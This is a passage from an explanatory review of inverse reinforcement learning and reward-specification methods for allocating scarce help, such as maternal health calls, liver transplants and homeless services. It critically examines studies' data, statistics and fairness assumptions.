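| Let the weights drift | 0.201 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

The obvious remedy for changing priorities, a separate fit for each period, did worse than ignoring the change. With only 500 decisions in total, each period had too few. The drifting model does better because neighbouring decisions inform each other. (Its lead in the first column is uncertain, because the results of the single fit varied widely between runs.)

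### Did the inferred weights follow the rules?

Hüyük and colleagues took their real data from the national registry, which covers 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 livers, about 100 a year, and compared each recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. The eight features included three blood measurements: creatinine, which reflects kidney function; INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; and bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally removes. Since 2002, American allocation has used these three to calculate a patient's Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which measures how sick the patient is.

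INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000, and their weights rose over the following years. The weights fell towards the end of the decade, when more patients were getting exception points, which give them extra priority for conditions that the laboratory results don't reflect, such as liver cancer. They rose again from 2015, when a cap on these points came in. The model had no information about these events.

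Bilirubin fits less well, because its importance did not rise until 2008 even though it is also part of the score. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that the formula gives it less weight (3.78, against 9.57 for creatinine and 11.2 for INR, all on logarithmic scales), so it mattered only once patients had become sicker. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result, and they themselves warn against running the method and then looking for reasons for whatever trends appear. By this standard, the best evidence is the rise in the importance of INR and creatinine after 2002, which anyone who knew the formula would have predicted.

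A feature's importance is also relative here, because it is the size of the feature's weight divided by the total size of all eight weights. The division cancels the choice sharpness, which multiplies every weight by the same factor. But it also means that a feature's importance can fall just because another feature's weight has grown.

It is less clear whose priorities these are. The US allocation system offers livers to patients largely in order of their MELD scores, so the rise after 2002 partly reflects a written rule taking effect. Recovering a known rule is a good test of the method, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can find unwritten priorities.

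The sample is also a problem. The registry data covered 308,912 patients, but the researchers excluded children, patients with missing measurements, and everyone who never received a transplant, which left 31,059. If they also drew the two alternative patients for each liver from this group, anyone who died waiting is missing from the comparison. A policy that regularly passed over a certain kind of patient until they died would then look better than it was. The two alternative patients may not have been real options either, for instance if they lived too far from the donor.

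### Accepting or declining an offer

After the rule has produced an offer, a clinician still has to accept it on the patient's behalf, and many decline in the hope of a better organ. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, studied these decisions, which are closer to expert judgement. Their model assumes that clinicians accept when they believe that accepting will lengthen the patient's life:

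P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(τ − c))),

where τ is the believed gain in survival, α is the sharpness of the choice and c is a threshold. The believed gain is a weighted sum of features of the patient and the organ. After each decision, a neural network updates the weights from the case, the decision and how long the patient survived. The beliefs may be wrong and may stay wrong, so the model does not need to assume that clinicians know the true effect of a transplant. The data identify transplant centres, not individual doctors, so the weights describe a centre's general practice.

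When the MELD score was introduced, it was the main consideration in accepting an organ offer. Its weight fell over the following years, and the policy became more stable. Chan and colleagues explain that clinicians became less willing to rely on a single score.

This result concerns whether a particular patient should take the liver on offer, while the growing importance of creatinine and INR in the other study concerns which patient gets a liver. Both findings can hold because a centre can rank patients by sickness and still turn down a poor organ for its sickest patient. The weight may also have fallen because, once offers go mainly to patients with high scores, the score varies less between offers and has less influence on which ones clinicians accept.

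Chan and colleagues tested how well the model predicted decisions left out of its training data. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted offer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen declined one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Learned beliefs that change over time | 0.824 |
| Copying decisions, neural network | 0.803 |
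| Copying decisions, linear model | 0.798 |
| Copying decisions, with a penalty on the implied rewards | 0.797 |
| Assuming that clinicians know the true effects | 0.553 |

Allowing beliefs to change improved on the best result from plain copying by about two percentage points. The last method estimated the effect of each transplant from the data, treated it as the reward, and predicted that clinicians would maximise it. It may have failed because clinicians misjudge the benefits or because the estimates are poor. Chan and colleagues suspect the estimates, because the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about cause and effect.

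The model also suggests that when a patient did badly after a declined offer, the centre became more willing to accept the next one, and that this shift was larger than the one after a good outcome. This is hard to interpret because the model receives each survival time immediately after the decision, whereas the centre may learn it years later. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is a death soon after the decision, which the centre would know about quickly.

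### Need before benefit

The weighted sums in these studies let a large enough advantage on one feature make up for any disadvantage on another. People may not accept such trade-offs. For example, a manager might call high-risk mothers first and consider uplift only when choosing among mothers at similar risk. If she did, any single gap inferred for B would depend on which pairs happened to come up.

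A strict order of this kind is called lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer two or more reward functions in order of priority. For each reward, a threshold ε sets how large a difference has to be before it counts. If the first reward of one option exceeds that of the other by Δ, the probability that the first reward settles the choice in its favour is

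1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(Δ − ε))).

The probability that the first reward determines the opposite choice has the same form, with −Δ in place of Δ. If the first reward determines neither choice, the two options count as equal on it, and the choice depends on the second reward.

One study applied this method to American liver allocation in 2019, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. It estimated each patient's need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the number of days the available liver would add. It then compared every recipient with the others waiting, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons. Because each liver accounts for about 620 of these, the data provide less evidence than the total suggests.

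With a single reward, the best-fitting weights were 0.0086 per day of benefit and 0.0137 per day of need, so a day of need counted 1.6 times as much as a day of benefit. With two rewards, the first depended almost entirely on need (0.0139 per day, against 0.0001 for benefit), and the second almost entirely on benefit. The threshold on the first reward was 0.8944, or about 65 days of need.

The numbers fitted by Hüyük and colleagues do not support their conclusion that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, which would guarantee the needier patient the organ. The table applies both models to two patients, with α set to 1 as in the study.

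| First patient's extra need | Second patient's extra benefit | Chance that the first gets the liver, one reward | Chance that the first gets the liver, two ranked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 200 days | 21% | 38% |
| 65 days | 200 days | 30% | 50% |
| 100 days | 200 days | 41% | 62% |
| 100 days | 1,000 days | under 0.1% | 60% |
| 300 days | 1,000 days | 1% | 96% |

At 65 days, the needier patient has an even chance. The fourth row shows that need does rank above benefit, because five times as much benefit hardly changes the result, but the ranking is much less strict than a lexicographic ordering.

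The finding agrees with American practice, where sickness determines who is offered a liver and clinicians then consider whether to wait for a better one. As with the drifting weights, the method recovered the outline of a known procedure. The article's main text does not report whether two ranked rewards predict new liver decisions better than one. It reports that comparison only for simulated cancer treatment, where two rewards predicted 92.4% of the simulated expert's preferences and one predicted 89.1%. That expert did rank two goals, however, so the two-reward model had the right form from the start.

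The three liver studies come from overlapping teams at Cambridge and use American transplant data, so they support each other less than studies by separate teams using separate data would.

### Removing decisions that depart from the consensus

Intensive care produces detailed records, and by 2019 Yu and co-authors had applied IRL to decisions about ventilation and sedation there. But some of the recorded decisions are bad, and an ordinary fit treats them as evidence of what clinicians value.

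Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to filter them out. They used records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, covering 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure (hypotension) and 6,224 with sepsis. They grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states for each condition and worked in two stages.

1. Fit a reward to all the records with maximum entropy IRL.
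2. At each step of a patient's stay, compare the expected reward of the next state under the treatment given with that under the best available treatment.
3. Average the shortfall over the stay and rank the patients by it.
4. Remove the stays with the largest shortfalls, half of all stays in the main analysis.
5. Fit the reward again to the rest.

The second fit changed which treatment came out best in some states. For hypotension, the states whose rewards changed mostly gained.

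Bovenzi and colleagues then asked which patients would gain most, by the new reward, if everyone received the consensus treatment. The hypotension patients differed by race, insurance and marital status. Black patients stood to gain more than white patients (a difference of 0.0098, p = 0.026), patients on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, more than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people (0.0111, p = 0.0098), and single patients more than married ones (0.0138, with a p-value reported as 0). The sepsis patients showed no such differences. The researchers suggest that sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leaves less room for bias. (The article's introduction attributes the differences to sepsis, but the test results are for hypotension.)

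These differences are small on a reward scale that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers compared four kinds of group in each of two conditions, and a Bonferroni correction for these eight tests gives a significance threshold of 0.00625. Only marital status, with a p-value of 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁰, clearly meets it. Race had an overall p-value of 0.036 and insurance had one of 0.007. The article's table marks language as significant and insurance as not, while its text reports the reverse.

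Patients whose stays were removed were not detectably more or less likely to die in hospital (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues rightly say that death is a crude measure and that a patient's return to normal vital signs might be more informative. They also report that the lowest-ranked stays tended to end in states with low reward. But the reward comes from the same records, so there is no independent evidence yet that the removed decisions were worse.

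### Is consensus a fair standard?

Ten managers at ten charities face the choice between A and B. Nine always call A, because her uplift is larger, and the tenth always calls B, because of what a complication could do to B. In a fit to all ten managers, 10% of the calls go to B, which gives B a gap of 0.40. By that reward, a call to B is worth 0.08 and a call to A 0.30. The tenth manager's decisions therefore have the largest shortfall, and the method removes them, although they were the only ones that took risk into account. In the second fit, every call goes to A, and B's gap can fall without limit.

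Agreement among experts is good evidence when they judge independently and make different errors, but not when they share a mistake. The procedure also removes a fixed share of the stays regardless of the quality of care. Because it evaluates only one step ahead, it penalises treatments whose benefits come later. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have no clear consensus, and that a poor first fit could cause the procedure to remove the wrong records.

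A clinician who departs from the usual treatment may also have seen something that the 200 states leave out. As with Rust's bus engines, choices alone cannot show whether this happened. One study of public allocation uses outcomes as well as choices.

### Caseworkers who make exceptions

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, examined how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned households to homeless services between 2007 and 2014, before federal policy required scores based on vulnerability. The two most relevant services here are emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is more intensive but generally better at keeping households from returning to the homeless system. The researchers asked how much of the caseworkers' behaviour a few simple rules could predict, and did not infer a reward.

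For each service, they fitted a decision tree with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, using 34 facts about each household. They then fitted a much more complex model to the same decisions.

| Service | AUC, short tree | AUC, complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A short rule explains much of how caseworkers decided, and most of the remaining variation isn't random. Even where the rule failed, caseworkers facing similar households tended to make similar choices.

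Pokharel and colleagues treat the decisions that the short tree gets wrong as uses of discretion, which mostly concerned less vulnerable households. When caseworkers gave transitional housing to a household that the tree would have assigned to a shelter, the household's expected gain was significantly larger than for a household chosen at random. When they made the opposite exception, the expected loss was no larger than for a random household. Both patterns are consistent with caseworkers using relevant information that the tree leaves out.

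If this is right, a method that removes unusual decisions could discard some of the best ones. However, the gains are based on a model's predictions of whether a household would have returned to the homeless system under the other service, since nobody can observe both outcomes. If caseworkers chose families for transitional housing who were coping better in ways the records omit, the model would overestimate the benefit of that housing. Some departures from a short decision tree may also reflect a lack of free places that day rather than a caseworker's discretion.

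### Two hundred million road segments

Google has tested IRL at a far larger scale than any allocation programme has. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers what travellers value in a route from trips recorded during navigation. The model has about 200 million states, one for each stretch of road. Even 28 mothers have more joint states than that. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each.

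The method also saves computing time by combining two kinds of planning. For the first few steps from the traveller's actual route, it calculates a full set of choice probabilities, as maximum entropy IRL does. Beyond that, it assumes the traveller takes the best route, which a standard search algorithm finds quickly. The method reduces to an older one that looks for the widest margin when there are no probabilistic steps, to Bayesian IRL when there is one, and to maximum entropy IRL when the number is unlimited.

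Accuracy is the share of trips where the recommended route exactly matches the one taken. Worldwide, accuracy for driving was 42.8% with Google's hand-designed reward, which combined travel time with penalties, and 49.6% with the inferred reward. The difference is about seven percentage points, which is the reported relative gain of 15.9%. The gain for two-wheelers was 24.1%.

The inference method mattered less than the form of the reward. In a smaller set of cities, the mixed method matched 45.5% of driving trips with a simple linear reward and 50.3% with the most flexible one. Bayesian, maximum entropy and mixed planning were all within half a percentage point of each other when they used the most flexible reward.

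Learning a reward rather than a policy also had a practical advantage. The best turn at each junction depends on the destination, so a copied policy would need separate instructions for every destination. With a reward, Google can calculate the value of every road once, store it, and use a fast search to find the route for each request. Researchers have argued since the start of the subject that rewards are useful because they transfer to new situations, and route-finding is a clear example.

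We can't expect the same success in call programmes. One driver's route doesn't limit another's, at least in this model, but calls are limited, so calling one mother means not calling another. Drivers also choose for themselves, so a route that matches what they do is probably one they like. A manager chooses on behalf of mothers, and matching her choices does not show that the mothers are better off. Even for drivers, measuring how well routes match their choices somewhat favours the existing system, since many of them will have followed the route that Google Maps suggested.

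### Testing more than prediction

The most common check on an inferred reward is whether it predicts held-out choices, but this can miss errors that matter. If the manager calls B in 80% of weeks, every gap above 1.5 predicts "B" and is right 80% of the time. Gaps of 1.6 and 3 are therefore equally accurate, although they lead to opposite choices between C and D, the two new mothers in the earlier example. A score based on predicted probabilities would separate the two gaps, but only if the choice sharpness is known.

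None of the clinical studies treated patients based on an inferred reward, so they cannot show whether this helps. ARMMAN could test the approach while changing few decisions, because a planner using the manager's inferred reward would make the same choice as she does most of the time. In the running example, the two differ in one week out of five. The charity could pick between their choices at random in those weeks, then compare how the mothers do. The result would suggest whether the manager's exceptions were mistakes or reflected something the inferred reward leaves out.

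Even that trial would not show whether the priorities were just. In St. Louis, the short decision tree for transitional housing accepts men who head a household and earn at most $666.50 a month if they are under 23 or have called the homelessness hotline before. It accepts women who head a household only if they are under 19. The difference may reflect which buildings took whom, what else was available to women, or prejudice, and the caseworkers' decisions would be equally predictable in each case. A reward function fitted to those decisions would repeat the difference in future decisions. To find out whether it should, someone would have to ask the caseworkers for their reasons and also talk to the households.

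## Stating priorities instead of inferring them

If a programme has to ask experts for their reasons anyway, it could start by asking and skip the inference. Experts can choose a fairness rule, describe what they want in a sentence, correct an existing reward function, or pick from a few finished policies. All the tests described below took place in simulation.

### Writing fairness into the objective

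The planners described so far add up rewards over all recipients. The planner in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) instead takes predefined groups of recipients and maximises either the value of the worst-off group or the product of all the groups' values, which economists call Nash welfare.

Their example has a budget of two units. With b units, the first group's value is 2b + 1 and the second group's is 4(b + 1).

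| What the planner maximises | Units to group 1 | Units to group 2 | Value of group 1 | Value of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The planner can find the last two answers by handing out the budget one unit at a time. To raise the minimum, it gives each unit to the group that is currently worst off. Group 1 starts at 1 and group 2 at 4, so group 1 gets the first unit. That raises its value to 3, which is still below 4, so it gets the second unit too. To raise the product, the planner gives each unit to the group whose value would grow by the larger factor. The first unit would triple group 1's value and double group 2's, so it goes to group 1. The second would raise group 1's value by two-thirds and still double group 2's, so it goes to group 2. Within each group, the planner helps the recipients with the highest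 Whittle indices.

Killian and colleagues describe a diabetes programme that sends out blood-sugar monitors. Under a guaranteed minimum of help for everyone, like the one Li and Varakantham impose, patients who would improve without a monitor would still get their share, leaving fewer for patients who need one.

The product and the minimum can also express preferences that reward gaps cannot. In the ten-week example, no choice of gaps could make a planner prefer sharing the calls between A and B. If each mother is treated as her own group, maximising the minimum gives B all ten calls, and maximising the product gives B nine and A one. A manager who wants five calls each can't get that from either rule. Both rules give B more calls because she listens less, and neither takes her risk of complications into account.

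Each rule has a weakness. Maximising the minimum can use up the budget on the worst-off group even if calls hardly help it. Maximising the product favours small groups, because one more listener is a 10% rise for a group with ten listeners but a 1% rise for a group with a hundred. Killian and colleagues correct for this by duplicating members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, dividing up the budget, and scaling the shares back. The correction depends on a conjecture about how a group's value grows with its size, which held in their experiments.

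They tested both rules in three simulated settings and measured inequality between groups with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups do equally well. In an artificial setting with 100 recipients and 20 units of help per step, maximising the minimum made inequality about 20 times lower than under the usual index rule, and maximising the product made it 10 times lower. The total hardly fell. With 33 units, maximising the minimum became wasteful, because much of the extra help went to two groups that could barely use it. In a model of a maternal health programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls, inequality fell by a factor of two to four, and the total dropped by at most 15%. The modelled programme could call 30% of its mothers at each step, whereas ARMMAN can call about 3%, so reducing inequality there could have a quite different effect on the total.

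A manager has to supply only the groups and the rule, but the choice of groups matters a great deal. If ARMMAN grouped mothers by district, a list could be fair between districts and still leave out the high-risk mothers in every one.

### A reward from a sentence

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, ask even less of the manager. She states her priorities in a sentence, and a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns that sentence into a reward function.

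1. The language model receives the sentence, a list of what the charity records about each mother, and instructions for writing code. It writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A simulator trains a policy on each candidate and works out what share of all the listening comes from each age, income and education group.
3. The language model reads these shares and picks the candidate that best fits the sentence.
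4. The chosen candidate becomes an example for the next round of writing.

The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation based on ARMMAN's records of 7,668 mothers. For each request, they had written the reward function they considered correct. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing mothers at random and 1 is the result of training on that reward function. ARMMAN's fixed reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempts 0.87, and the full procedure 0.93.

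Those scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of each sentence, but a sentence can be read in several ways. For a request to favour older mothers, the researchers' reward gave the oldest group a gap of 2.1 and everyone else 0.1, a ratio of 21. In a published example, the language model first gave the oldest group 1.7 times the gap of the others, then lowered this to 1.2 times after receiving the simulated results. All three ratios are fair readings of "favour". WHIRL's directives are ambiguous in the same way.

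The language model can also misidentify which mothers a request is about. One request concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who rely on a husband's or family phone. On average, only 6% of the features in the model's final rewards for this request were the intended ones. The resulting policies still did reasonably well, and Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have found other features that correlate with the intended ones. They expect health experts to check the simulated shares before anyone uses such a reward. This check seems essential, since most managers would learn little from the code alone.

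### Choosing by a stated rule

Requests often contain more than one priority. If a manager asks to prioritise both low-income mothers and older mothers, every candidate reward strikes some balance between the two groups. In Behari and colleagues' procedure, the language model chooses that balance, and nobody can see how. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the model sometimes heavily favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward when another candidate was better for both.

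Their Social Choice Language Model still uses the language model to write 20 candidate reward functions, but chooses among them with a formula. A separate step first scores each candidate on each wish, usually by simulation. To score a candidate on "prioritise older mothers", for instance, the program has the language model write a reward for this wish alone, then measures how well the candidate's policy does by that reward. Finally, a rule chosen by the manager combines the scores. The rule can be the sum, the product or the minimum, as in the work on equity, but applied to wishes instead of groups of mothers.

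Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the scores do limited damage. If every score is between 0.9 and 1.11 times its true value, the chosen reward achieves at least 81% of what the best candidate would under the manager's rule. But the "true value" depends on the language model's interpretation of each wish. If its interpretation of "technically challenged" is wrong, even an accurate score measures the wrong thing.

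The tests covered 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The mothers' behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's data, but the effects of calls were invented because the charity had made too few calls to estimate them well. Under all three rules, the new method with simulated scores did significantly better than letting the language model choose, both for the two named groups together and for whichever of them gained less.

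A request can also affect mothers it doesn't mention. When a manager asked to prioritize low-income mothers, listening fell among highly educated mothers, because income and education are related. Verma and colleagues let the manager also ask that the distribution over education, or any other feature she has not named, stay the same. In the table, "shift" measures how far that distribution moved.

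| Who chose the reward | Wishes | Gain for the named groups | Shift elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Priorities and no side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Stated rule (sum) | Priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Stated rule (sum) | Priorities and no side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model in words to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain for the groups that were supposed to benefit. Putting the same wish into the formula cut the shift by two-thirds. (The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% is about 1.75 times the combined uncertainty of the two figures, so it suggests an improvement but doesn't rule out chance.)

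However, "no side effects" means no change from the distribution under R(s) = s, which is the list that ARMMAN's staff complained about. If that list already neglects mothers with little schooling, also asking for no side effects preserves that neglect.

### How much does detail help?

A natural response to vague requests is to write longer ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested this on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with two goals in each. They had a language model read the code of the true reward and describe it, probably in more detail than any person could without that code. A language model then wrote a reward function from the description. Unlike in Behari and colleagues' procedure, the model had no simulated results to learn from.

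They compared the result with their own method, EARS. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes that differ in at most two features, which keeps the questions easy. It fits a weight for each feature to answers about which outcome in each pair is better. In this test, a language model that had the same detailed description gave the answers.

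The table shows how well each reward ranked 500 simulated histories. A score of 1 means the same order as the true reward, and 0 means no relation.

| Goal | Reward written from the description | Reward fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, steady restrictions | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose: low health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose: low cost and low risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
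| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For the sixth goal, a balance between infections and restrictions, the written reward failed too, and the fitted one reached only 0.32. For the first glucose goal, the detailed description was hardly better than no description, which scored 0.16. The language model was Gemini 3, far newer than the Gemini Pro used in the two ARMMAN studies, so the failures aren't just due to an outdated model. However, each figure is an average of only three runs.

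This is consistent with the 0.93 that Behari and colleagues report. A reward for call lists needs little more than a weight for each group of mothers, while the pandemic simulator describes each day with 312 numbers. Their language model also received the outcomes of its rewards and could revise them. For ARMMAN, the finding is mainly a reason not to use a reward straight from a prompt, however careful the prompt.

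Comparisons would suit a call programme. A manager could say whether she prefers 300 low-risk and 100 high-risk listeners or 200 and 150. If she is indifferent, she values a high-risk listener at twice a low-risk one. She can answer without an opinion on uplift. But the tests with simulated human answers used at least 1,000 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of one person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can judge imagined outcomes sensibly. With two or three groups of mothers, a few dozen questions might be enough.

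### Correcting a reward that already exists

ARMMAN's reward function has some value. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about the goal. The designer presumably chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it is good evidence about the goal in those situations but weak evidence in others.

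Suppose ARMMAN had written R(s) = s after a pilot in which every mother was at low risk. Equal gaps would have worked well, but so would any reward that gave high-risk mothers a different gap, since there were none to call. The pilot therefore doesn't determine B's gap. A planner that takes the written reward literally would set it to 1, while one that uses inverse reward design would keep a range, perhaps from 1 to 3, and either act cautiously or ask. The original tests of inverse reward design used small simulated worlds in which a robot avoided a type of terrain that its designer had not considered.

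Inverse reward design requires the expert to supply a reward and say which situations she had in mind when she wrote it. It works poorly if the reward was already bad in those situations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list it among the methods that assume a written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but that assumption fails in their own benchmarks.

Their preference-based repair, described earlier, can start from a reward that is badly wrong. Suppose the planner calls A, the reference policy calls B, and the manager, acting as judge, prefers the reference policy's list. The correction could raise the reward for what she preferred or lower it for what she rejected. The method tends to lower it, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high somewhere. It also tends to leave the reward unchanged wherever the original ranking agreed with the judge. Both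 tendencies weaken over the rounds, in case they are wrong.

ARMMAN's reward arguably gives too little weight to high-risk mothers rather than too much to the others, but the distinction doesn't affect a call list. Only the ratio of the high-risk gaps to the low-risk gaps matters, so lowering every low-risk gap to below two-thirds has the same effect as raising every high-risk gap above 1.5.

A theorem shows that once further rounds no longer change the policy, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the judge's standards, provided the judge makes no errors and compares every possible pair of histories. If the reference were ARMMAN's old rotation, the repaired planner would be no worse than rotation by the manager's standards. Real comparisons would fall well short of those conditions. A ten-week history of 2,127 mothers is too much for anyone to read, so the manager would judge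 summaries, and whatever the summaries leave out can't be repaired.

In all four simulators, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference, even though three of the reference policies copied expert demonstrations, human driving or real pandemic strategies. In the glucose simulator, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

### A short menu of policies

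All these methods still end in a reward or a rule that someone has to choose. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, would rather show the manager a few finished policies and let her pick. They start from a family of rules that contains the sum, the product and the minimum. If x₁ to x_N are the values of N groups, the score is

[(x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) ÷ N]^(1/p).

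At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it ranks them by the product of the values being averaged, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the smallest of those values.

The parameter p is hard to choose because managers have little sense of how 0.6 differs from 0.8, yet the two values give very different schedules in the ten-week example. At p = 0.6, the best schedule is five calls each, which neither the product nor the minimum gave. At p = 0.8, it is all ten calls to A.

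The method covers the whole range of p with a few policies. It starts with a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy still achieves a set share of the best possible score, such as 90%, adds the best policy for that new p, and repeats until p reaches 1. In a test based on ARMMAN's programme, a single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best score at every p, and two achieved 98.2%. One policy picked at random achieved 47.9%. The candidates came from a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so "best" means the best in that set.

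Kim and colleagues illustrate the menu with three ARMMAN policies, each shown as a bar chart of results by age and education. A manager can compare bar charts much more easily than values of p. She makes one choice at the end, although someone must first decide which groups the charts show.

A menu can guarantee a high score without containing what the manager wants. In the ten-week example, a menu of two schedules, all ten calls to A and all ten to B, achieves at least 97% of the best score at every p. If she wants five calls to each, her schedule isn't on the menu. The two extremes score almost as well as hers even at p = 0.6, because the formula gives nearly the same score to schedules she would consider completely different. It might be better to choose policies that differ in who gets called, even if that makes the menu slightly longer.

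### Choices or statements?

Researchers disagree about whether large allocation programmes have any demonstrations to learn from. Behari and colleagues remark that expert examples may not be available where money and data are short, and Verma and colleagues say that their setting has none. Both are writing about ARMMAN, the charity for which Jain and colleagues designed WHIRL, an IRL algorithm. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since WHIRL also starts with an instruction and generates its demonstrations from it. Records of real decisions exist where people decide case by case, as transplant centres and the St. Louis caseworkers did. A charity could also create some by having a manager pick three names from a list of twenty and repeat this fifty times, since nobody can rank 2,127 mothers by hand.

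Deciding what to do is harder when her choices and statements conflict. Suppose she says that a high-risk mother's listening counts 2.5 times as much as a low-risk mother's, but calls B in only 60% of weeks. With β at 10, her choices imply a ratio of only 1.70. For C and D, the new mothers with uplifts of 0.15 and 0.30, the stated ratio ranks C first (0.38 against 0.30), while the implied ratio ranks D first (0.30 against 0.26).

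One reason to rely on her choices is that she made them with particular mothers in mind, and each call she gave to one was a call that another didn't get. Her choices may also reflect knowledge that she can't put into words. In contrast, she gave up nothing by stating the figure of 2.5, and she might say 2 next week. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that this kind of inconsistency persists however much data one collects, because the same person judges differently at different times. It proposes trusting divided answers less. If she prefers one outcome 70% of the time, the method might train as if she preferred it 56% of the time, depending on a caution setting.

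A stated priority is at least about values, whereas the expert's choices also depend on what she believes about uplift, on habit and on how busy the week was. Other people can also argue with a stated priority. A colleague, or a mother in the programme, can object to "2.5 times" in a meeting, but is unlikely to notice a tendency in ten weeks of call logs.

None of the main experiments in this section included an IRL method among its baselines. Jain and colleagues compared WHIRL only with other IRL methods and with one crude hand-written reward. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the repair study, where corrected rewards beat policies copied from demonstrations, but copying is not IRL, and a formula stood in for the human judge. (A direct comparison may exist elsewhere in the literature.)

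Such a study would be cheap to run. The same managers could pick names from short lists, state their priorities and compare outcomes, and researchers could fit a separate reward to each kind of answer. Scoring the results would be difficult. Testing how well each reward predicts the managers' later picks would favor IRL, while asking the managers to rate the resulting lists on paper would favor the methods that start from statements. A fairer test might show the managers the cases where the rewards disagree, such as C and D, along with the trial evidence on uplift, and let them debate those cases before they answer.
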